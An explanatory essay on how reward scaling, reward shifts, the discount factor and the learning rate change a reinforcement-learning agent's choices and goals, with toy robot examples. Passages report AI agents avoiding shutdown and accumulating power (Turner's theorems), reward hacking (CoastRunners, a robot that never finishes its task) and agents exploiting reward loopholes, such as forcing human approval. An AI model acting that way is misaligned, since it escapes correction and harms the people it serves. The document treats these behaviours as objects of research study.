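Their remedy was to stop setting the temperature, 1/β, by hand. Instead, the designer chooses a target for how random the agent's choices should be on average. The algorithm raises the temperature when the choices become less random than the target and lowers it when they become more random. The same target rule worked for both the benchmarks and Minitaur, and a real Minitaur learned to walk in about two hours. The experiment also showed that with a fixed temperature, the agent's choices grew steadily less random during training because its values grew.

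With automatic tuning, the theorem holds again in principle. The agent now maximizes reward while staying at least as random as the target. Multiplying all rewards by c doesn't affect the target, so the best policy stays the same and only the temperature changes, by a factor of c. In the example with two rooms, halving the rewards would also halve the bonus. The blue room would be worth 0.5 and the green one 0.47, so the blue room would again rank first. Real algorithms only approximate this, because the temperature takes time to adjust.

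Several newer methods make learning less sensitive to reward scale. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements*, trained an agent to estimate how widely its returns vary and used that estimate to control the size of its updates. On a simulated running robot, the agent performed about equally well at every reward scale they tried. Without the adjustment, it struggled to learn when they multiplied rewards by 0.1 or 0.01.

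A more common approach is normalisation, which subtracts the average from a learning signal and divides by its standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that normalising advantages often helps in practice but changes the exact direction in which the policy moves. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, explains that when nearly all rewards are the same, dividing by their tiny standard deviation hugely magnifies small differences. *K-Score* (2026) replaces the running average with a Kalman filter, which treats each return as a noisy measurement of an underlying signal, because ordinary normalisation works poorly when the rewards change as the agent improves.

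The choice of normalisation can greatly affect performance. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) changed only the estimate used to normalise one reward, and the average pass rate over three training runs fell from 97.8 to 70.4 per cent. Luck played a large part, since one of the altered runs still reached 98.5 per cent while the other two reached 57.5 and 55.2.

All these experiments measured performance. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) comes closest to giving a tolerance range. It counts a reward scale as usable if the agent's reward rate, divided by the multiplier, is at least 80 per cent of its rate at the original scale.

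### Values learned at the old scale

The theorem applies to agents that have fully learned from the new rewards. An agent that first learned from the old rewards can hold a mixture of old and new values for a while, and this mixture can rank options differently from either set.

Suppose the robot has learned that blue is worth 1.0 and green 0.8. The designer then cuts all rewards by 30% while the way to green is blocked. The robot keeps using blue, whose value falls to 0.7, but green's value stays at 0.8 because the robot can't visit it. When the way to green reopens, the robot prefers green, even though a visit now gives a reward of only 0.56. At a learning rate of 0.1, six visits lower green's value to 0.69, just below blue's, and the robot prefers blue again. If it kept visiting green, green's value would settle at 0.56.

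An increase can do more lasting harm. This time the designer multiplies all rewards by 1.4 while blue is out of reach. Green's value rises to 1.12, and blue's stays at 1.0. When blue becomes available again, a robot that always takes the highest-valued option goes to green, gets the 1.12 it expected, and never learns that blue's reward is now 1.4. Occasional random choices would fix this, as would lowering green's value, but the prediction errors alone will not.

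For these two options, outdated values can reverse the order only if the multiplier falls below 0.8 or rises above 1.25. A programmer could avoid the problem by multiplying every stored value by c when the rewards change. PopArt's rescaling of value estimates would not do this, since it is designed to preserve the network's existing outputs. Normalising the returns can help. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that if every episode has the same length and the agent normalises its returns within each round of training, changing the reward scale between rounds does not affect standard policy-gradient learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's choices directly, so this guarantee doesn't cover values that an agent stored earlier and still relies on.

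Rats show something very like an outdated value. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes describes an experiment in which rats learned, while hungry, to press a lever that gave them access to a food compartment. When tested on a full stomach, they pressed the lever as often as ever but did not go into the compartment. Rats that had learned on a full stomach pressed slowly when tested hungry, but entered the compartment often. The rats' interest in the compartment changed with their hunger, but their interest in the lever still reflected the old reward.

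In a second experiment, rats that had never lacked salt learned that whenever a small stick popped out of the wall, a device would spray disgustingly salty water into their mouths. They came to avoid the stick. Experimenters then injected them with chemicals that cause the feeling of severe salt deprivation. Almost at once, the rats ran to the stick and gnawed it, although they had never experienced salt as pleasant.

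Byrnes explains both results with the two subsystems. The learning subsystem predicts that salt is about to arrive, and the steering subsystem reacts to that prediction according to what the body needs, so it can reverse its reaction without new learning. But he proposes that such specific predictions fade when an outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away. The general estimate of a plan's value covers much more distant outcomes, but it has to be relearned from experience. The timing evidence fits this fairly well, since later experiments found that relearning mattered only slightly for almost immediate consequences and more for distant ones.

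If a brain-like AGI worked this way, even a uniform change to its rewards would take effect unevenly. Its reactions to imminent outcomes would change immediately, but its long-range plans would take longer to change. Like the rats at the lever, it might set off towards something and lose interest on arrival. This is a prediction by analogy. A test that measured only reactions to imminent outcomes would miss the lag.

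### When only one drive changes

An agent that keeps trying its options eventually corrects outdated values. Changing the relative strength of two drives has a permanent effect, because the values the agent then learns are accurate for the changed rewards.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1.0 from the blue charger, which satisfies its need for energy, and 0.8 from a window, which satisfies its curiosity. If the designer multiplies curiosity rewards by k and leaves energy rewards unchanged, the window's reward becomes 0.8k, and the robot prefers the window when k is greater than 1.25. More experience only makes the robot more certain of this preference. When there are many outcomes, the two with the closest rewards that satisfy different drives limit how far k can rise before a preference changes. If something else satisfied curiosity for a reward of 0.95, an increase of just over 5 per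 cent would make the robot prefer it to the charger.

No general theorem can guarantee that strengthening one drive leaves the best policies unchanged. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from uniform scaling, potential shaping is the only change to a reward function that preserves the best policies in every possible environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates their result. In potential shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ to every place and adds γ·Φ(next) − Φ(previous) to the reward for each step. Over an endless run, almost all the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy. Strengthening one drive doesn't have this form, so there is some environment in which it changes what the agent should do.

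Normalisation could cause such a change by accident, because an engineer might regard two ways of stabilising training as interchangeable when only one preserves the robot's goals. Suppose energy rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and curiosity rewards have one of 0.5. Dividing each drive's rewards by their own standard deviation leaves the energy rewards unchanged and doubles the curiosity rewards, well past the limit of 1.25. Dividing the total reward by a single number would keep the balance between the two drives.

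A uniform change might also have uneven effects in a brain-like agent. Byrnes uses "valence" for the signal that makes a thought or plan attractive or unattractive. In *“Valence Disorders” in Mental Health & Personality*, he suggests that people's drive to be admired depends on how much they admire the other person and how much they think that person admires them, both of which involve valence. If the drive were the product of the two, doubling all valence would quadruple the reward for being admired but only double the reward for eating. If a meal started at 1.0 and admiration at 0.8, a uniform increase of more than 25 per cent would make admiration more rewarding than the meal, because 0.8c² exceeds c when the multiplier c is above 1.25.

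The product is only the simplest way to make Byrnes's suggestion precise, and he calls the post speculative. But the arithmetic applies to any agent whose rewards depend on its own learned values, so a designer of such an agent cannot assume that turning up one global control will strengthen every drive in proportion.

Ordinary hunger and thirst change the balance between drives all the time, and the salt-deprived rats went from disgust to eagerness in minutes. The term "goal drift" would be useless if it covered every such swing. A fair test of a brain-like agent has to compare its rankings before and after the change in settings while it is in the same internal state, for example equally hungry both times.

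### When gains grow and losses do not

A gamble offers an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 12 units of reward. Its average reward is (10 − 12) / 2 = −1, so an agent that gets 0 for refusing will refuse. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 1.25, the average becomes −1.25, and the agent still refuses. If the designer multiplies only the gains by 1.25, the possible gain rises to 12.5 while the possible loss stays at 12. The average is then +0.25, and the agent accepts. The agent switches to accepting once the gains are more than 1.2 times their original size.

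Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of change is never safe in general for choices under risk. To keep an agent's preferences between gambles over whole courses of events the same, the designer may only scale all rewards uniformly, apply a restricted form of potential shaping, or alter rewards for events that cannot happen.

Amplifying gains doesn't change the order of single, certain rewards. A gain of 10 is still better than a gain of 5, and both are still better than a loss of 12. Forced choices between such outcomes would therefore show no drift. To detect drift, the experimenter would have to add gambles or plans that combine gains with losses. For example, a job that brings a certain loss of 12 and a certain gain of 10 becomes attractive once gains grow by more than a fifth.

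The same thing can happen if a setting amplifies positive prediction errors instead of gains, as in some models of dopamine drugs. If positive errors count k times as much as negative ones, the learned value of this gamble settles, on average, at (10k − 12) / (k + 1), which also becomes positive when k passes 1.2. The agent has then misjudged the gamble, but its choices look the same as those of an agent that has come to care less about losses.

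### Shifting every reward up or down

Adding a constant b to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, provided the agent only compares options. The constant adds b / (1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their order stays the same, as *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) also argues. Adding it is also harmless if every attempt lasts the same number of steps. But it can cause problems when the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts.

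Suppose a robot loses 0.1 reward per step for the battery power it uses and receives 1 for finishing its job. When it is one step from the end, finishing is worth 0.9, while wandering forever brings only negative reward. The designer then adds 0.2 to every step, perhaps to make the robot less hesitant, so each step now earns 0.1. With γ at 0.99, wandering forever is worth 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 and finishing is worth only 1.1, so the robot learns to stay near the end of its job and never complete it.

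At this discount factor, adding just over 0.11 per step would have been enough. With γ at 0.9, wandering is worth only 1.0, so the robot would still finish after a shift of 0.2 but not after one of 0.22. Two settings that each look safe alone can therefore cause a reversal together.

A downward shift has the opposite effect. Say the robot is five steps from finishing and can also switch itself off in one step for no reward. Ignoring discounting, finishing is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and switching off is worth 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. If the designer subtracts 0.2 from every step, finishing is worth −0.5 and switching off −0.3, so the robot switches itself off.

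A designer can use Skalse and colleagues' definitions to repair the reward function. A constant shift is a form of potential shaping in which Φ is the same everywhere, but Φ must be zero wherever the task ends, so the last step must receive b / (1 − γ) instead of b. In the example with γ at 0.99, the designer would have to add 20 to the reward for the final step and 0.2 to the reward for every other step. A chemical or software setting that raises all rewards equally does not make this correction.

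Byrnes's account of the brain suggests that a baseline shift could matter even in a life without clear endings. In his model, a person often considers one thought at a time. If the thought's valence is positive, it persists and any movement it involves goes ahead; if negative, the brain discards it and tries another. Because valence is compared with zero, adding a constant can change the result, but multiplying by a positive number cannot. The restatement of Ng's theorem similarly cautions that shaped and unshaped agents may behave differently if their choices depend on the absolute level of their values.

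Byrnes suggests that a strong negative shift would look like depression, since nearly every plan, including getting out of bed, would fall below zero. He guesses that even a bedridden person would still scratch a very itchy insect bite, because the most attractive thoughts would stay above zero. A strong positive shift would look like mania, with almost any idea seeming good enough to act on. The order of the plans doesn't have to change in either case. But a person who acts on the first idea that comes to mind will often do something they would have ranked quite low if they had compared it with the alternatives.

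## Discount rate: when a small change reverses a choice

Lowering the robot's discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.8 reverses its choice at the fork. At 0.9, the strong charger is worth 2.43 and the weak one 2. At 0.8, the strong charger is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92, so the robot prefers the weak one once it has updated its values. The two chargers are worth the same when 3γ² = 2, which is at a γ of about 0.816.

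If the robot chooses by softmax, its behaviour changes gradually around that point. With β at 5, it goes right 90 per cent of the time when γ is 0.9, 52 per cent at 0.82, 40 per cent at 0.8 and 7 per cent at 0.7.

By the scaling theorem, an agent's choices stay the same when every reward grows by the same factor, but they can change when γ does. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about where these reversals can happen and how many there can be.

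### Intervals with a constant best policy

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) states the result in this form, which goes back to David Blackwell's work in 1962.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives a proof that the best policy can change at only finitely many values of the discount factor γ. For a fixed policy, the value of each state equals its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving these equations together gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so the values can be equal at only finitely many points unless they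 are equal at every γ. There are finitely many policies to compare, so the total number of points where the best one can change is also finite.

At the fork, the better choice changes only once, at a γ of 0.816. In other problems, it can change back as γ rises. Suppose option A gives a reward of 4 at once and 10 two steps later, while option B gives 13 after one step. A is worth 4 + 10γ² and B is worth 13γ. At a γ of 0.3, A is better, at 4.9 to 3.9. At 0.6, B is better, at 7.8 to 7.6, and at 0.9, A is better again, at 12.1 to 11.7. An experimenter who tested the agent only at 0.3 and 0.9 would wrongly conclude that the whole range between them was safe.

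The known upper limits on the number of switches are very loose. Turner (2022) proved in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that in a problem with n states, two policies can swap order at any given state at most 2n − 1 times. For ten states with two actions each, summing this limit over every state and every pair of policies gives a total limit of almost 100 million switches. Turner conjectures that the true maximum grows only with the square of n.

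Turner proved that for almost every reward function, a given γ does not lie on an edge. An agent therefore nearly always has some room to raise or lower γ before reaching an edge. The theorem gives no minimum width for that room, so it might be 0.1 or a billionth.

Changing γ never reverses some agents' choices. If each action always has the same result and only one state gives a reward, the best policy at every γ is to reach that state as fast as possible. If results are random, γ can matter even with a single reward. Suppose a shortcut reaches a charger half the time and otherwise leaves the robot stranded, while a safe route always works but takes one step longer. The safe route is better only if γ is above 0.5. In deterministic environments, γ can affect the best policy only if some set of rewards would create a choice between less now and more later. According to Turner, the vast majority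 of deterministic environments allow this.

The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the average outcome. Pitera and Stettner explain why it does not carry over directly to an agent that dislikes risk. Discounting shrinks the stakes of later gambles, so such an agent worries less about their risk, and its best action in the same state can depend on how much time has passed. It may therefore have no single fixed policy that could stay optimal across an interval of discount rates. The result can also fail in a world with infinitely many states. A brain-like AGI would run on a finite computer, but it could distinguish so many situations that having finitely many would help little in practice.

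### A small reward nearby and a large one far away

Suppose a robot can stay where it is and receive a reward of r on every step, or travel for D steps without reward and then receive a larger reward, R, on every step. Staying is worth r / (1 − γ) and travelling is worth γ^D · R / (1 − γ). Travelling is better if γ^D is greater than r/R, so the choice switches at

γ = (r/R)^(1/D)

*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) uses this kind of problem to show how hard it can be to choose a suitable γ. If the nearby reward is a tenth of the distant one, the switching points are as follows.

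| Steps to the large reward | γ at which the choice switches | Best choice at 0.99 | Best choice at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.891 | Travel | Travel |
| 100 | 0.977 | Travel | Travel |
| 200 | 0.989 | Travel | Stay |
| 500 | 0.995 | Stay | Stay |

Cutting γ from 0.99 to 0.98 therefore makes the agent give up the goal 200 steps away, though it still pursues the one 20 steps away. At 0.98, the far goal is worth less than a fifth as much as staying.

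The cut from 0.99 to 0.98 looks tiny because γ is a misleading scale for patience. A better scale is the horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is the total discounted value of a reward of 1 on every step. The cut halves the horizon from 100 steps to 50, and the furthest goal worth travelling to falls from 229 steps away to 113. Going from 0.5 to 0.49 shortens the horizon by only 2 per cent. Making the nearby reward smaller helps surprisingly little. If it were a hundredth of the distant one, the switching point for the 200-step goal would fall only from 0.989 to 0.977.

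The horizon also limits how much the agent can lose. Denis restates a bound from earlier work for agents whose rewards all lie between zero and some maximum. If the agent plans perfectly but with a lower γ, its loss, judged at the original γ, is at most the most any agent could earn multiplied by the proportion by which the horizon shrank. Halving the horizon can therefore lose up to half of that maximum. The actual loss can be much smaller. In the 200-step example, travelling was worth 13.4R at a γ of 0.99 and staying was worth 10R, so the robot loses about a quarter of the available value by staying. In the long run, though, its average reward per step is 90 per cent lower than if it had travelled.

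Denis also tested a learning algorithm close to the switching point in a similar problem. With γ less than a ten-billionth above that point, the agent settled for the small reward in all five runs. With γ at 0.85, about 0.003 higher, it learned to seek the large reward in all five, though each run took around 100 billion steps. The two sets of runs also differed in the error Denis allowed the algorithm, which was 0.05 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The successful runs had the looser limit, so this difference does not explain the failures. The two options have nearly equal values close to a switching point, so small learning errors can decide between them. A real agent's tolerance range is therefore likely to be a little less dependable near its ends than the formula suggests.

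It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether γ or the reward function is at fault. OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and the boat circled to collect points without finishing the race. OpenAI blamed the reward function, whereas Denis suggests that the boat may have been too short-sighted. However, OpenAI reported that the boat scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players. If circling really scores more over the whole game, a more patient agent would circle too.

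### Where the best policy stops changing

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every γ from some point up to 1. Blackwell proved that every finite problem has at least one such policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik define a slightly stronger threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. In the problem with a goal 200 steps away, that threshold is 0.989. A designer who starts above it can raise γ as close to 1 as they like without changing the best policy, so the tolerance range has only a lower limit.

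The threshold may be extremely close to 1. If a robot can have a reward of 0.999 on every step starting now or 1 on every step starting one step later, its threshold is 0.999. If the smaller reward is 0.999999 instead, the threshold is 0.999999. The wrong choice loses little reward in these cases, but the threshold is also close to 1 when a large reward is far enough away. Denis proved that to find a safe γ for problems with a nearby distraction, a designer needs to know the small reward, the large reward and the greatest distance between them. If any one of these is unknown, every γ is too low for some problem consistent with the other two.

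*Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known worst cases. When chance plays a part, a problem with n states can have a threshold that corresponds to a horizon on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, or about a million steps for 60 states. Even without chance, the necessary horizon can grow faster than any fixed power of n. The paper improves the general bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, but any such bound requires whole-number rewards and probabilities with a known common denominator, or an equally restrictive assumption.

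A less demanding aim is to get the highest average reward per step in the long run. For problems without chance, whose rewards are whole numbers no larger than W, a horizon above 8Wn³ is always enough, where n is the number of states. The example with a goal 200 steps away has 201 states. If its rewards are 1 and 10, the formula gives a horizon of about 650 million steps, while the choice actually switches at a horizon of 87. The guarantee is correct but too loose to use for tuning an agent.

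A designer also can't set γ extremely close to 1 to be safe. Allamigeon and colleagues note that some methods for learning in an unknown environment need experience in proportion to the cube of the horizon, so with those methods a horizon ten times longer would need about a thousand times as much experience.

### Does a new discount factor change goals or only patience?

Changing the discount factor γ cannot reverse a preference between two rewards that arrive after the same delay, which suggests that γ affects patience but not goals.

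But an agent wants many things because of what they lead to. Suppose a robot can pick up either a battery, which gives a reward of 1 at once, or a key to a chest that gives a reward of 2 ten steps later. At a γ of 0.95, the key is worth 1.20 and the robot takes it. At 0.9, the key is worth 0.70 and the robot takes the battery. The robot's choice reverses at a γ of about 0.933, even though the two objects are equally close.

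The robot's goals have drifted by the definition used here, because its ranking of the battery and the key has reversed. If the robot were brain-like, it would also want the key less, since a learned value in such an agent is roughly a desire. Most of what people learn to want beyond immediate pleasures, such as savings, qualifications and a good reputation, is more like the key than the battery because its rewards come later. If a brain-like AGI's acquired goals were similar, lowering γ would weaken those with the most distant rewards the most, while its immediate rewards would keep their old order. This prediction follows from how value functions are calculated, but no one has tested it on an agent with goals that rich.

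A change in γ can also look like a change in exploration. Suppose two sources give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 on every step. Their values are 100 and 90 when γ is 0.99, but 50 and 45 when γ is 0.98. A softmax agent with β at 0.2 would choose the better source 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second, even though it ranks the sources the same way in both. Multiplying every reward by 1 − γ removes this side effect, because the value of a steady source then equals its original reward per step.

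### Changing the rewards to keep the old choices

A designer who needs a different γ can in principle preserve the agent's choices by changing its rewards as well. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that for any reward function and any two discount factors between 0 and 1, there is a new reward function that has the same optimal policies at the new factor, γ′, as the old one had at γ. If V*(s) is the best achievable value of state s under the old settings, the new reward is

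R′(s) = V*(s) − γ′ · (expected V* after the best action)

V*(s) equals the old reward plus γ times the same expected value of the next state, so the formula adds a bonus of (γ − γ′) times that value to the old reward.

At the fork, with γ at 0.9, the strong charger is worth 3, the last stretch of the passage is worth 2.7 and the first stretch is worth 2.43. If γ falls to 0.8, the bonus is 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 for the last stretch and 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.27 for the first. Entering the passage is then still worth 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.8² × 3 = 2.43, so the robot still turns right. If γ rises to 0.95, the bonuses become small penalties of 0.15 and 0.135.

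This method is exact, but the designer must first solve the problem under the old settings to find the best achievable values. The new rewards also fit only one environment. If both chargers broke, the robot would still walk down the passage because it would earn a bonus for doing so. The designer would have preserved its choice at the fork by making it value the route for its own sake.

### Which actions bring power

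Turner and colleagues also asked how γ affects an agent's interest in power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power available in a state by drawing many reward functions at random and averaging how well an optimal agent could do from that state under each one. They exclude the reward for the state itself, since the agent is already there, and rescale the result so that it does not grow just because γ does.

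Which of two states offers more power can depend on γ. Suppose door A leads to a corridor, beyond which the agent can settle in any of three rooms, while door B lets it settle in either of two rooms straight away. The corridor and every room have random rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of two such rewards averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4. The power behind door B is therefore 2/3 at every γ. The power behind door A is (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, because the agent must first take the corridor's reward, which averages 1/2. Door A gives more power only when γ is above 2/3.

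Turner's thesis notes that a policy may seek power at one discount rate (γ) and not at another, and proves that the ranking of states by power stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Changing γ can affect behaviour more than it affects power. In one of his examples, going right gives an agent more power at every γ above zero. Yet at a γ of 0.12, under one distribution of random rewards, going the other way is optimal about 91 per cent of the time.

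Raising γ so that an agent plans further ahead might also make it seek more control over its surroundings, even if its final goals stay the same. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent maximises its long-run average reward. They conjecture that agents with a γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. However, the theorems apply to perfect planners in finite worlds, with all possible reward functions counted equally, whereas designers choose reward functions with some care.

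### What an observer with the wrong discount factor may infer

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent's behaviour and tries to infer its reward function. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that any error in the observer's assumed discount factor γ, however small, can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

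Potential shaping explains why. An observer who assumes a discount factor of γₒ cannot tell a reward function from the same function with γₒ·Φ(next) − Φ(previous) added, because both lead to the same behaviour at γₒ. If the agent's true discount factor is γ, the addition is equal to

[γ·Φ(next) − Φ(previous)] + (γₒ − γ)·Φ(next)

The first part is harmless at γ, but the second is a real change in the rewards. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91 when the true value is 0.90. If Φ is 1,000 at some place and zero elsewhere, the observer may credit the agent with an extra reward of 10 for going there, even if the agent has no interest in the place. This error grows in proportion to Φ, which can be arbitrarily large.

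The agent keeps the same reward function throughout the argument, and the error is entirely the observer's, so the theorem does not prove that a tiny change in γ gives an agent new goals. The agent's own choices usually survive a small enough change in γ, because the agent is some distance from an edge. The theorem also covers the worst case, and an observer who watches the agent in several environments, or who prefers simple explanations, may do much better.

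The result matters for measuring drift because an experimenter who changes an agent's γ, but infers its goals using the old γ, may report a new goal that the agent doesn't have. Forced choices between outcomes at the same delay avoid this problem because they don't depend on an assumed γ. The result would also apply directly to an AI that learned its goals by observing people. If it misjudged how patient they were, it might adopt goals they never had.

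### Values stored under the old discount factor

An agent that relies on stored values takes time to respond to a new γ. Suppose the designer lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.8 in the trained robot, which always takes the option with the higher value and learns at a rate of 0.1. The robot still values "right" at 2.43, so it goes right on the next trip, and a test on the first day would find no change. Each trip then slightly lowers the value of the passage, which in turn lowers the value of "right". After 26 trips, the value of "right" falls below 2 and the robot switches to the weak charger.

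If the designer now restores γ to 0.9, the robot does not go back to choosing "right". It values "right" at just under 2 and, as can happen after a change in reward scale, never tries it again, so the outdated value is never corrected. In this case, a single random trip down the passage would raise the value above 2 again. A robot that had explored longer at the low setting would need more trips.

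A model-based agent can respond faster because it recalculates the value of its plans, but the result depends on how far ahead it looks. If the robot looks one step ahead and relies on its stored value of 2.7 for the rest, it values "right" at 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.16 and keeps going right. If it looks all the way to the charger, it values "right" at 1.92 and turns left at once. If a brain-like AGI combined planning with stored values, its short plans might change before its long-term projects, as they might after a change in reward scale.

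### Many discount factors in one brain

So far the agent has had a single γ, but brains seem to have many. Masset, Tano and colleagues (*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, *Nature*, 2025) recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks and found that different neurons discounted future reward at different rates. A neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in the other, which suggests that the rate is a lasting property of the cell. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, *Nature*, 2025) found similar variety in discounting, and also found that neurons differed in how they responded to reward size. They could estimate when a reward was likely to arrive and how large it would be using less than half a second of the neurons' combined response to a cue.

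An agent that averages several discount factors can reverse its choices even when its settings stay the same. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to values calculated with a γ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.95. At the fork, the weak charger is worth 2 and the strong one is worth 3 × (0.25 + 0.9025) / 2, or about 1.73, so the robot prefers the weak one. Ten steps before the fork, the weak charger is worth 0.60 and the strong one 0.81, so the robot sets out for the strong one, then switches to the weak one at the fork. People and animals often show this pattern, and Masset and colleagues suggest that a mixture of discount rates could help explain it. An experimenter who tested such an agent at different distances before and after changing a setting could easily mistake this ordinary reversal for drift.

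A mixture offers another way to change patience. If the designer leaves both discount factors alone but raises the weight on 0.95 from 50 per cent to above 64 per cent, the robot prefers the strong charger at the fork too. If serotonin does influence patience, it could work this way, by shifting influence between groups of neurons without changing the rate of any single cell, although that is speculation. The weight may be easier to adjust safely than γ because the value of a fixed plan changes linearly with the weight. Two plans can therefore swap order at most once as the weight changes, whereas options A and B swapped twice as γ rose.

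However, mixtures make goals harder to infer from behaviour. Skalse and Abate's 2024 work on partial identifiability showed that if an agent does not discount exponentially, even complete knowledge of its behaviour is generally not enough to work out which policy would best serve its preferences. Neither of the teams that recorded from mice altered the neurons' discounting to see which rewards the animals would then prefer, so a brain's tolerance range for this setting remains unknown.

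## Learning rate: how fast old goals fade and what freezing them costs

Reward scale and the discount factor affect which values an agent's learning settles on. The learning rate α affects how fast the agent reaches those values, how long old values last, and how much they fluctuate by chance during learning. If α is too high, a run of bad luck can reverse the agent's ranking of outcomes. Setting α to zero preserves the ranking permanently, including any mistakes in it.

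### How long a learned value lasts

Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old value and fills the rest with new evidence. After n updates the value is

Q(n) = (1 − α)^n · Q(0) + α · [G(n) + (1 − α)·G(n−1) + … + (1 − α)^(n−1)·G(1)]

where Q(0) is the starting value and G(i) is the return from the agent's i-th try, as *Leveraging the Variance of Return Sequences for Exploration Policy* (2020) sets out. If the rewards stop, every G is zero and only the first term remains. Half of the old value is gone once (1 − α)^n falls to one half, which takes about 0.69/α updates. That is 693 updates at an α of 0.001, 69 at 0.01 and 7 at 0.1.

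An agent with a long memory is also slow to respond when a reward increases. Suppose the robot's blue charger gives 1.0 and its green one 0.8, and the designer raises green to 1.2. The robot's estimate of green's value has to rise halfway from 0.8 to 1.2 before it overtakes blue's, which takes the same 693, 69 or 7 visits to green.

The formula is in terms of updates, so how long the fading takes depends on how often they happen. At an α of 0.1, a robot that checks a dead charger every minute loses half of its attachment to it in seven minutes, while one that checks once a month takes seven months.

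Under the 1/t rule, which gives every past experience equal weight, the learning rate keeps falling but never reaches zero, so values become steadily harder to change. After a robot has received 10,000 identical rewards from a charger, it takes another 10,000 visits without reward to halve the charger's learned value.

### How often noise reverses a ranking

A high α lets go of outdated values quickly, but it also makes the agent overreact to luck. Suppose a charger's rewards vary randomly around a fixed average with variance σ². In the formula above, each reward has a weight, and the variance of the sum is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

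α²·σ² · [1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …] = σ² · α / (2 − α)

With σ² equal to 1, the variance of each estimate is about 0.005 when α is 0.01 and 0.053 when α is 0.1. The difference between two estimates has twice that variance. If the two chargers' true averages are 0.2 apart, the robot ranks them wrongly whenever noise shifts the estimated difference by more than 0.2 in the wrong direction.

| Learning rate α | Updates until half of an old value is gone | Updates until 1% is left | How often the ranking is wrong |
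|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 4,603 | Less than one time in a billion |
| 0.01 | 69 | 459 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 44 | 27% |

The last column assumes that rewards follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, and that the averages and α never change. It also assumes that the robot has learned long enough for its starting values to no longer matter, and that it keeps updating both values independently. A robot that mostly returns to its favourite breaks this last assumption, because a few bad visits can make it avoid the better charger permanently.

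Under these assumptions, the robot's ranking is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time once α exceeds about 0.015. If the chargers were 1.0 apart, the limit would be about 0.31. Multiplying all rewards by the same number would not change either limit, because the gap and the noise would scale together.

A forced choice during one of these spells would look like goal drift, though the ranking corrects itself as long as the agent keeps learning. If the designer stops the learning during a spell, the error becomes permanent. At an α of 0.1, freezing the robot's values at a random moment would fix them in the wrong order 27 per cent of the time. Even at 0.01, an agent with twenty independent pairs of outcomes like this one would have a 37 per cent chance of being frozen with at least one pair reversed. The designer could avoid most of this risk by lowering α gradually before the freeze, or by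 freezing an average of many past values.

### Separate rates for beliefs and desires

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes asks whether the designer of a brain-like AGI should at some point freeze its desires while its world-model, which learns separately, keeps improving.

Updates to the world-model pull it towards how the world is, as the designer wants, but updates to the value function pull it towards a reward function that may contain mistakes. A high learning rate for the world-model therefore risks little beyond noise and forgetting, whereas a high rate for the value function also makes the agent adopt the reward function's flaws sooner. Byrnes rules out stopping world-model updates, since an AGI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. He thinks stopping value-function updates is less crazy, at least in some situations.

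Stopping desire updates might make the agent less capable. Byrnes expects the loss to depend on how much the agent relies on planning, which can continue without new desires, and how much on learned habits, which can't improve without updates. A robot that looks one step ahead and uses a stored value for the rest of the route would lose more capability than one that plans all the way to the charger. He suspects that a designer could let the useful habits continue to update but keep them too weak to override the desires that matter for safety. No one has built an agent that could test this.

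### What continued updating does

Byrnes calls the updating of desires "sculpting" and letting it run too long "over-sculpting". He argues that it is hard to write a reward function without loopholes. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, an agent could get more reward by forcing people to approve. Each update brings the agent's desires slightly closer to the reward function, so with enough experience they will match the loopholes too.

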